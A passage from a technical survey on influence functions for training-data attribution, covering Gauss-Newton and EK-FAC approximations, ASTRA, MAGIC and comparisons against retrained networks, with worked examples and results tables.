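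### From the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix

The first simplification drops the remainder $R$ from $H = G + R$. Written out,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2 f_{i,k}(\theta),$$

where $f_{i,k}$ is the network's $k$-th output on example $i$. As noted earlier, $R$ is small when the network fits nearly every example or is very wide, though the second case also needs a learning rate low enough to keep the outputs almost linear in the parameters during training.

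With cross-entropy, $R$ can also vanish when the network fits no single example closely. Suppose that 100 training examples have identical inputs, 70 labeled "cat" and 30 labeled "dog", and that the network predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The loss derivative for the "cat" logit is −0.3 on 70 examples and 0.7 on the other 30, so the derivatives sum to zero. The second derivatives depend only on the input, so they are the same for all 100 examples and the contributions to $R$ cancel. This matters for language models because the next word is often unpredictable. But long passages rarely repeat exactly, so the cancellation relies on averaging over similar contexts and is only approximate.

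In networks built from rectified linear units, $R$ affects only the entries of the Hessian that link one layer to another. Hong and colleagues give the example of a network with output $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$. The output is piecewise linear in each weight separately, so its second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, while the mixed derivative is $x$ whenever $w_1 x$ is positive. A method that keeps only the curvature within layers therefore gets the same matrix whether it starts from $H$ or from $G$, and dropping $R$ adds no further error for such networks.

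Optimization researchers like $G$ because it is numerically stable, but Hong and colleagues point out that this stability is not evidence that $R$ is irrelevant to influence scores.

### One block per layer

The next simplification sets to zero every entry of $G$ that links two layers. This leaves one square block per layer, and one can invert each block separately. For ten layers of equal size, this reduces the computation needed for inversion by a factor of 100.

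The missing entries describe how similarly two layers affect the outputs. If $J_{i,a}$ and $J_{i,b}$ are the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters of layers $a$ and $b$, the missing block is

$$G_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J_{i,a}^\top B_i\, J_{i,b}.$$

A network with one weight in each of two layers and output $w_1 w_2 x$ shows what this can do. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, with squared error and a single input $x = 1$,

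$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{and without the link,} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the product almost unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is zero. The curvature in the direction that raises both weights equally is 2. The simplified matrix gives 1 for both directions. In this network, all gradients lie along the steep direction, so the only error is that the scores are about twice as large as they should be. In a nonlinear network, gradients also have components along nearly flat directions, so the ranking can change too.

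Some theory supports ignoring the links. Hong and colleagues cite results showing that cross-entropy weakens the coupling between a network's units as its predictions become confident, and that the coupling at random initialization is relatively weak when there are many classes. These results cover only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, not deeper networks.

### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

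A single block can still be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to train networks faster, replaces such a block with two matrices of a million entries each.

Let $a$ be the layer's inputs, with a 1 appended for the bias, and let $d$ be the gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to the weights is the matrix $d\,a^\top$. Written as one long vector, it is the Kronecker product $a \otimes d$, which multiplies every entry of $a$ by the whole of $d$. For the usual losses, the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average outer product of this vector with itself:

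$$G_l = \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top \otimes d d^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[d d^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

The label must be sampled from the network's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues warn that using the training labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, with less favourable properties. People usually sample only one label per input to save computation, which adds some sampling error.

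K-FAC is fast because it replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, and the inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. To apply this inverse to a vector, one reshapes the vector into a matrix $V$ with the shape of the layer's weights and computes $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. The two inversions are done once per network and reused for every query.

The step would be exact if a layer's inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. It fails, for example, in a layer with two inputs, one output and no bias, where half of the examples have inputs (2, 0) and $d$ = ±1, and the other half have inputs (0, 1) and $d$ = ±4. The true curvature is 2 for the first weight and 8 for the second. K-FAC multiplies the average squared inputs, 2 and 0.5, by the average squared gradient, 8.5, to get 17 and 4.25. This reverses the order of the two weights and more than doubles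 the total curvature, because averaging inputs and gradients separately ignores the fact that large inputs came with small gradients.

### EK-FAC: the same directions with corrected eigenvalues

The principal directions of $A \otimes S$ are the Kronecker products of the principal directions of $A$ and $S$, and each eigenvalue is a product of one eigenvalue from each. EK-FAC, which George, Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one. With the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, the approximation is

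$$G_l \approx Q\,\Lambda\,Q^\top, \qquad Q = Q_A \otimes Q_S, \qquad \Lambda_{jj} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q^\top (a \otimes d)\big)_j^2\Big].$$

Sindlinger and colleagues note that the correction takes one extra pass over the data. Damping is then simple, because adding $\lambda$ to the matrix's diagonal only adds $\lambda$ to every entry of $\Lambda$.

In the example above, the principal directions are the two weights themselves. EK-FAC measures the exact curvatures along them, 2 and 8.

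The correction can't repair directions that are wrong. Suppose now that half the examples have inputs (2, 1) with $d = \pm 3$, and the other half have (2, −1) with $d = \pm 1$. The true block and both approximations are

$$G_l = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 8 \\ 8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{K-FAC} = \text{EK-FAC} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true eigenvalues are about 23.5 and 1.5. The correction has changed nothing, and the smallest eigenvalue is more than three times too large.

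This kind of error is systematic. EK-FAC's eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the true block in a rotated basis, and the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix lie between its smallest and largest eigenvalues. So apart from sampling error, EK-FAC never underestimates the curvature of a layer's flattest direction, and usually overestimates it. Dropping the links between layers has the same effect on the whole matrix. Both simplifications therefore act somewhat like extra damping in the flattest directions. K-FAC's eigenvalues can fall outside the true block's range, as the 17 in the first example shows.

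Layers that reuse their weights need further assumptions. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. If the gradients from 512 tokens are independent with mean zero, the curvature is 512 times that of one token, but if they are identical, it is $512^2$ times as large. Real text falls between these two cases, and where it falls depends on the direction. Grosse and colleagues expect grammatical roles to vary almost independently from token to token, while a text's topic affects all of them. They compute $A$ and $S$ as if tokens were independent, then measure $\Lambda$ with the full gradient of each sequence. The corrected eigenvalues are right on average for the chosen directions, though the directions may still be wrong. Convolutional layers, which reuse weights across an image, need two more assumptions about how gradients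 and inputs vary from place to place.

Grosse and colleagues apply EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) parts of their transformers and treat all other parameters as fixed, so the scores estimate what would happen if only the MLP weights could change. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) lists the omission of attention and normalization layers as a limitation of the method.

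EK-FAC's memory use depends on a layer's shape. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores $M/P + P/M + 1$ numbers per weight, which is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for one with four times as many outputs as inputs. Grosse and colleagues saved memory on their 52-billion-parameter model by splitting $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each. In a test on a smaller model, splitting reduced the correlation with the unsplit scores only slightly.

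### The test that made EK-FAC popular

Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They report that the largest models previously studied with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. To justify the switch from LiSSA, they compared EK-FAC, LiSSA and plain gradient products each with the PBRF.

The small-scale tests used MLPs with two hidden layers for two regression tasks and for classifying handwritten digits and images of clothing, and a ResNet-20 for classifying small colour photographs. For each task, each method was evaluated by the Pearson correlation between its scores and the PBRF's on 500 random training examples, averaged over ten random test examples. A similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters used five queries.

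EK-FAC correlated better with the PBRF than gradient products did on every task, and about as well as LiSSA. It was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over the ten test examples, even counting the time to fit its matrices. LiSSA has to solve a new system for each query, while EK-FAC needs only a few matrix multiplications once its matrices are ready, so its speed advantage is smaller for a single query.

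Grosse and colleagues optimized the PBRF with a different algorithm, Adam, and ran it to convergence in the small-scale tests, whereas Klochkov and Liu matched their LiSSA and PBRF runs. Grosse and colleagues also included gradient products, which a heavily damped score would resemble. The gap between these and EK-FAC suggests that the curvature mattered.

The comparison with LiSSA is less convincing. Grosse and colleagues set the number of LiSSA steps to the number of data points, which is only about a thousand for one of the regression datasets. Bae and colleagues had used 5,000 or 10,000. If LiSSA hadn't yet converged in the flat directions, EK-FAC only matched an unconverged solver, and running LiSSA for longer might have given better results. The reference for the language model is also uncertain, because Grosse and colleagues approximated the PBRF with many Adam steps and say they can't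 be confident of solving it accurately in large models.

EK-FAC and the gradient product were also each used to rank 100,000 training sequences for the prompt "Inflation is often measured using". EK-FAC's top 50 included 36 sequences containing "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", while the gradient product's top 50 included 10. Shared words don't prove influence, but it is hard to trust a method whose top results are mostly unrelated to the query.

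EK-FAC is still used for large models. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses EK-FAC's directions and eigenvalues to compress each training gradient to one bit per coordinate.

### Measuring the cost of each step

A test against the PBRF can't measure how much accuracy is lost by dropping $R$, because the PBRF's own curvature at the trained parameters is $G$. Hong and colleagues measured this by retraining instead. They trained small networks on 1,617 of 1,797 images of handwritten digits and computed influence scores with each matrix in the chain, from the full Hessian to K-FAC. They then calculated each matrix's LDS from about 5,000 retrained networks per setting.

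The networks in the main experiment had eight layers of 16 units and roughly 3,000 parameters, few enough to compute every matrix in full. Hong and colleagues chose tanh units, whose smooth curvature gives $R$ entries within layers too. They used the pseudo-inverse described earlier, with an eigenvalue cutoff of $10^{-4}$, instead of damping.

They also measured how far each approximate matrix $\hat H$ was from inverting the true Hessian:

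$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\lVert H \hat H^{-1} v_i - v_i \rVert^2}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2},$$

where the $v_i$ are training gradients. A perfect inverse would return each gradient unchanged.

The LDS generally fell, and the error rose, in moving from the Hessian to $G$, then to separate blocks, to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. The table shows what percentage of the total change between the Hessian and K-FAC came from each of the four steps, for three lengths of training.

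| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to blocks | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

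Hong and colleagues describe the 71.6 as percentage points of LDS, but it must be a share of the total loss, because each column adds up to 100. The table therefore doesn't show how much each step lowers LDS in absolute terms. At 1,000 epochs the methods' scores are close together, so 47% of the loss there may be a small amount.

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 41% to 60% of the error. Hong and colleagues call it the main source of error, which is true at 10 and 100 epochs, but at 1,000 epochs the step from the block-diagonal approximation to EK-FAC contributes more. As the network trains, more of the error comes from inaccurate eigenvectors, which EK-FAC shares with K-FAC, relative to the inaccurate eigenvalues that EK-FAC corrects.

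The steps that add the most error are often not the ones that lower the LDS most. At 10 epochs, dropping $R$ causes 3.5% of the error and 72% of the LDS loss, while moving from blocks to EK-FAC causes 30% of the error and slightly improves the LDS. This is probably due in part to how error is measured. In a direction where the true curvature is $h$ and the approximation has $\hat h$, the error is $(h/\hat h - 1)^2$, so an approximation with a tenth of the true curvature has an error of 81, while one with ten times the true curvature has an error of only 0.81. Halving every eigenvalue would give an error of 1, even though it would only double the scores and leave the LDS unchanged.

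The measure also does not account for how much a direction contributes to the scores, so a large error in a steep direction can distort a ranking less than a small error in a flat one. In a steep direction with $h = 100$ and $\hat h = 10$, the error is 81, but the inverse changes only from 0.01 to 0.1. In a flat direction with $h = 0.001$ and $\hat h = 0.01$, the error is 0.81, but the inverse drops from 1,000 to 100.

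Depth had a clearer effect than width. In deeper networks, all methods had a lower LDS and a higher error. The links between layers made up a larger part of $G$, contrary to what the theory for shallow networks might suggest, and K-FAC's directions matched the true ones less well. The share of the LDS loss due to separating the layers rose from 9% with one layer to 25% with four and 26% with eight. Increasing the width from 32 to 128 units changed little, except that the share of the error due to dropping $R$ grew from 1.3% to 9.2%, although $R$ should vanish in very wide networks. Perhaps 128 units is too narrow for that, or the other errors shrank faster.

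These were tiny networks with one kind of layer, and Hong and colleagues caution that the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger ones. They also did not vary the $10^{-4}$ cutoff. This matters most for the first step, because $H$ and $G$ have different eigenvalues and the cutoff removes different directions from each. Some of the drop in LDS at that step could come from the cutoff instead of from $R$.

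### Is the Gauss-Newton matrix an approximation or the right answer?

Bae and colleagues found that replacing $G$ with the full Hessian made influence estimates agree less well with the PBRF on all four datasets they tried. Hong and colleagues found that replacing the Hessian with $G$ made the estimates worse at predicting retraining, especially after short training. Both results can be correct, because the curvature of the PBRF's objective is exactly $G$, while the curvature of the ordinary training loss also includes $R$.

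The disagreement should therefore be large when $R$ is large and disappear as $R$ shrinks, and the table shows this pattern. After 1,000 epochs, dropping $R$ accounts for only 5% of the LDS loss. The choice between the two matrices hardly matters for a small network trained until it fits its data. If training stopped early, a method can match the PBRF closely and still miss part of the effect of retraining.

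It is harder to explain why the Hessian did so well after 10 epochs. The classical derivation assumes a minimum, and a network that has trained so briefly is unlikely to be at one. If its Hessian has negative eigenvalues beyond the cutoff, inverting them gives those directions a negative factor. The formula for $T$ steps of LiSSA also describes how gradient descent responds to a small constant push when the loss is quadratic, but its factor $\big(1 - (1 - sh)^T\big)/h$ is positive even when $h$ is negative. Either the negative directions contributed little to these scores, or some other feature of the Hessian compensated for their effect. Repeating the experiment without the negative directions would help show which.

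Wei and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since LiSSA predicted the effect of further training better with $G$ than with the full Hessian. But the difference may come from the solver, since Hong and colleagues computed their inverses directly instead of using LiSSA.

### ASTRA: starting from EK-FAC and continuing

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* combines EK-FAC with LiSSA in an algorithm called ASTRA. With $\hat G$ for the EK-FAC matrix, the update is

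$$u_t = u_{t-1} - s\,(\hat G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u_{t-1} - v\big].$$

The bracket is the same as in LiSSA, and apart from sampling noise, $u$ stops changing only when the bracket is zero. ASTRA therefore has the same solution as LiSSA, and EK-FAC changes only the steps taken to reach it. Multiplying by EK-FAC's inverse lengthens the steps in flat directions and shortens them in steep ones. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the first update gives exactly the EK-FAC solution. In practice, ASTRA starts from that solution and improves it.

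In the earlier example, with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 and damping of 0.1, LiSSA needs about 4,650 steps of size 0.009 to get within 1% of the solution in the flattest direction. If EK-FAC has the right directions but its curvatures are each wrong by a factor of two, at 200, 0.5 and 0.02, ASTRA with a step size of 0.7 gets within 1% in all three directions in ten steps, ignoring sampling noise.

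Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on MLPs trained on handwritten digits, images of clothing and two regression tasks, on a ResNet-9 trained on small colour photographs, and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They compared the scores with 5,000 to 10,000 retrained networks per setting, or 1,000 for GPT-2. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping, so any difference in LDS comes from ASTRA solving the system more accurately.

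ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings, and its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores of networks trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. ASTRA's largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, where the averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. One would expect EK-FAC to do worst there, because convolutional layers need the two additional assumptions.

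These results weaken the earlier case for EK-FAC as a full substitute for an iterative solver. A fully converged LiSSA should have less solver error than EK-FAC, which only approximates the solution LiSSA converges to. Many people chose EK-FAC because some public comparisons had found that LiSSA did worse than plain gradient products. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the LiSSA runs in those comparisons were unfinished or badly tuned. LiSSA's best step size varied a hundredfold between tasks, while 0.01 was the best step size they tried for ASTRA in all four tasks where they compared the two methods.

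ASTRA took 200 or 300 iterations per query. Wang and colleagues consider this a small addition when a search has to compute the gradient of every training example anyway. The iterations would be a much larger part of the total computation when measuring the influence of only one training example on one query.

ASTRA may also leave some of EK-FAC's error in place if it runs for too few iterations. In each direction, it removes error at a rate proportional to the ratio of the true damped curvature to EK-FAC's estimate, so it is fast where EK-FAC underestimates the curvature and slow where EK-FAC overestimates it. The published settings for ResNet-9 are 200 iterations, a step size that starts at 0.00014 and halves every 50 iterations, and momentum, which makes each step about ten times as effective. If these numbers apply to the update above, ASTRA removed about 73% of the error where EK-FAC's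 damped curvature was ten times too small, but only about 1% where it was ten times too large. With the much larger steps used for GPT-2, it would have removed 95% even in the slow case. The ResNet-9 scores might therefore improve with more iterations.

More accurate solutions did not always help. On images of clothing, ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC was much larger when Wang and colleagues averaged over several networks. They suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle there, and that it limited how much a better solution for one network could improve its predictions. They also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, a method that divides training into segments and estimates how an example's effect in each segment carries through to the end. Computing the effect within a segment more accurately raised the LDS. They found no evidence that a more accurate calculation of how the effect carries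 through later segments also raised it, and used EK-FAC for that part.

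## Comparisons with retrained networks

When influence functions were first tested against retraining in a neural network, their estimates matched the retraining results well. The match was poor in later tests on larger networks, and researchers disagreed about whether the estimates or the tests were at fault.

### The finding of fragility

Koh and Liang began with a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. They picked one test digit that the model had misclassified, took the 500 training examples with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each of them in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely with both conjugate gradient and LiSSA.

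Koh and Liang (2017) trained a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, on a tenth of the MNIST digits. After 500,000 steps it still hadn't converged. For each of the 100 most influential examples, they continued training for 30,000 steps without that example. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.86. The conditions favoured close agreement, because the network was tiny, retraining started from the trained parameters, and all the examples had large influence scores.

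Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success extended to other networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also much lower for networks with eight layers than for shallow ones. Using LiSSA instead of the exact inverse made little difference, so the solver was not the main cause of the low correlations.

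Larger networks were retrained with the 40 most influential training images left out one at a time, again starting from the trained parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
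|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The first column supports the claim that estimates get worse in deeper networks. But with 40 training images, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so the three lowest values in that column can't be distinguished from zero or from each other. The effect of weight decay is also less consistent than on Iris. On CIFAR-10, the estimates were better without it for three of the five networks.

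The choice of training examples mattered too. In the small network, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential digits and poor for 100 digits at the 30th percentile of the scores. Some of this drop occurs because correlation is lower when the true effects vary less, even if the estimates are equally accurate. Suppose every estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 in the top group and 0.5 in the lower group, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.45.

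The last test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and two test images. The correlations were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues doubted the retraining they had used as a reference. Two more epochs of training on the full dataset, with nothing removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Removing one of 1.2 million images is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect. The retraining results therefore mostly reflected the extra training, an effect that Bae and colleagues later separated out as part of the non-convergence gap.

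### Was the evaluation at fault?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Using an analysis of variance, they found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation with retraining. They attribute the earlier trend to a lack of statistical testing.

However, their experiment was a weak test of the effect of depth. They computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and fine-tuned only that layer when they removed an example. With the lower layers fixed, fitting the last layer is a convex problem no matter how deep the network is, and influence functions are known to work well on convex problems.

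The poor results for larger networks are harder to dismiss. Epifano and colleagues ran each experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 ten times and found a significant correlation between estimated influence and the effect of retraining only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. The accuracy of the estimates fell sharply as the number of parameters grew, which Basu and colleagues had also reported.

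Epifano and colleagues argue that retraining is a bad reference in these cases. When they continued training the MNIST network without one example, its test loss jumped, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. The influence formula describes how a minimum moves, so it can't predict a jump to another one. They also object to the Spearman correlation, which is 0.85 both in a plot where the Iris estimates lie close to a straight line and in one where the MNIST estimates stray far from it.

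Later measurements by Bae and colleagues support this diagnosis, since most of the gap between the estimates and the results of retraining came from differences between the procedures. But whatever the cause of the gap, the estimates are still wrong as predictions of what retraining would do.

### How long a prediction holds

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence functions and concludes that four can be repaired. Convexity, for example, is unnecessary. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point of the loss, the reweighted loss also has a stationary point nearby, and the usual formula gives its position to first order. If the Hessian has flat directions, one can hold the parameters fixed along them and invert the Hessian in the remaining directions.

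The Hessian formula does not account for the path of training, so retraining may not reach the nearby point that the formula predicts. TracIn, an alternative method, adds up gradient products from checkpoints saved during training, but it treats the steps as independent, even though a change at one step alters every later step.

To include this effect, let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after $t$ steps with respect to the weight removed from an example. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

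$$r_{t+1} = (\mathbf{I} - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, g_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$ and $g_t$ is the example's gradient there. TracIn keeps only the last term. If $H_t$ and $g_t$ stayed constant, this would be the LiSSA recursion without damping, and $r_t$ would approach $H^{-1}g$ whenever that recursion converges.

Schioppa and colleagues could not fix one assumption, that the parameters change in proportion to the weight removed. In a direction with negative curvature, the derivative $r_t$ grows at every step. The most negative eigenvalue in their ResNet experiments was about −5. If the curvature stayed at −5 and the learning rate were 0.001, each step would multiply $r_t$ by 1.005, and a thousand steps would multiply it by about 147. As the derivative grows, linear extrapolation is accurate only for smaller changes in weight.

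In Schioppa and colleagues' experiments with ResNet and the language model BERT, the derivative grew faster than linearly with the number of training steps, and influence functions' predictions became less accurate as training continued. This happened even with all randomness removed. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of fine-tuning for a limited number of steps, but not the effect of retraining in general. They use this to correct a model's wrong predictions with a few gradient steps on the influential examples.

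Even a correct derivative can give no indication of the effect of removing an example. In the two-parameter model used earlier to illustrate the warm-start gap, training from (0, 0) on examples A and B ends at (2, 0). It still ends there, though more slowly, if B has only a thousandth of its original weight. It ends at (1, 1) only if B's weight is exactly zero. The derivative of the converged parameters with respect to B's weight is therefore zero, even though deleting B moves them from (2, 0) to (1, 1).

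### Differences between training runs

Retraining from scratch with a new random seed gives a different network even when the data are the same. If the difference between two runs is larger than the effect of one example, a single retraining provides little information about that effect.

Suppose the loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, and removing an example raises its mean by 0.001. The difference between the means of $m$ runs with the example and $m$ runs without it has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/m}$. For the effect to be twice this error, $m$ must be 80,000. Noise also limits how strongly any method's estimates can correlate with the measured effects. If the seed noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true effects, even perfect estimates will have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the measured effects.

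Removing groups of examples makes the problem easier, and the LDS relies on this. If examples' effects are independent, the standard deviation of the effects is about 22 times as large for groups of 500 as for single examples, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 500.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than invalid. It treats a trained network as a random sample from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and holds that attribution should predict how removing an example changes this distribution. The change can be measured as a shift in the mean of some output, an increase in its variance, or a distance between the full distributions before and after removal. The LDS measures only the shift in the mean.

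Removing a training example can greatly change how much predictions vary between training runs while having little effect on their mean. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. On MNIST, influence functions identified digits whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed that it did. These digits were different from the ones whose removal moved the mean most.

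The framework also gives influence functions a justification that doesn't require a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study the derivative $r_t$ from the recursion above, with random batches and a learning rate that gradually falls towards zero. They prove that if training converges to a local minimum, then under further conditions $r_t$ approaches

$$H^{+} g + (\text{a component in the flat directions of } H),$$

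where $H^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $H$. Adding $\tfrac{1}{N}H^{+}g$ to the parameters of a trained network therefore gives approximately a network that the same training run would have produced without the example. Repeating this for many trained networks approximates the whole distribution of retrained ones. So what influence functions estimate is a small shift that differs from one network to the next, and its average over networks estimates the mean effect.

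This theorem and Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence predictions get worse with more training can both hold, because the theorem covers training runs that settle and the finding concerns runs that don't. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that $r_t$ stays bounded, whereas Schioppa and colleagues warn that the derivative can grow without bound. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also exclude runs that end at a saddle point, where they expect the derivative to diverge.

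The experiments used a network trained on a small dataset about concrete strength. The correlation between the changes predicted by the full recursion and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The component in the flat directions barely affected the predictions. This is good evidence that the two approximations agree once training has settled, at least in a small network.

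A second theorem treats the trained networks as samples from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. In the limit where all the probability is on the global minima, no small, smooth shift of the parameters brings the distribution closer to the one for the reduced dataset than the shift given by influence functions. The theorem requires the removed example to have the same loss at every global minimum.

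### Differentiating through the training run

The recursion for $r_t$ suggests estimating influence by following the training run instead of inverting a matrix at the end. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), such an estimate can account for the learning-rate schedule and when an example appeared in training. It also gives less weight to directions with low curvature, where the parameters have had little time to respond in a finite training run.

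Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute this derivative exactly in *MAGIC*. They fix the seed and data order, train the network, then work backwards from the query's loss through every update, adding up how much each example's weight contributed at each step. One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query.

SOURCE approximates the same derivative from a few checkpoints. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* explains that SOURCE treats the gradients and the Gauss-Newton matrix as stationary within each training segment, which gives a simple formula for an example's effect in that segment.

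Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with different random 1% subsets removed. MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because its prediction is a linear extrapolation.

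Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, repeated this kind of comparison for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They included SOURCE and TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients to search very large datasets. The table gives mean correlations over 50 queries and 400 retrained models, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Spearman (LDS) | Pearson |
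|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Methods that follow the training run more closely score higher. MAGIC's score also shows that a linear prediction can be almost perfect for small removals in these networks, so the other methods' low scores must come mainly from their approximations or from a mismatch between what they estimate and what the test measures.

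Such a mismatch is likely. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the seed and data order fixed when they retrain, so their test measures how one particular run would have changed with different training data. Bergson's trainer can also remove an example by setting its loss weight to zero, which leaves the order and the batches unchanged. An estimate of the average effect over seeds has a lower maximum correlation on this test. If half of the variance between subsets were specific to one seed, a perfect estimate of the average effect would reach a correlation of only 0.71. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect predictions for individual runs would give the average effect, but that predictions for individual runs can't be recovered from the average.

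The table also limits how well EK-FAC and MAGIC can agree with each other. If two methods have Pearson correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same measured effects, their correlation with each other must lie within

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

For a query with the average correlations in the table, this gives a range from 0.09 to 0.48. When the subsets are random and equal in size, two methods' summed predictions have the same correlation as their scores for individual examples, apart from sampling error. EK-FAC and MAGIC therefore agree only weakly to moderately about which Wikipedia passages affected a typical prediction.

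Following the training run exactly takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the network, so EK-FAC soon requires less computation in total as the number of queries grows. Both MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from training, which developers of open-weight models often don't publish. MAGIC also requires the trained network to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and with many standard training procedures it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the data's influence during those steps.

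Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC by retraining a larger model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model partly on biosecurity text and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. They did not try other attribution methods on this task, so one that needs less compute might have found many of the same tokens.

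### Estimating influence by sampling

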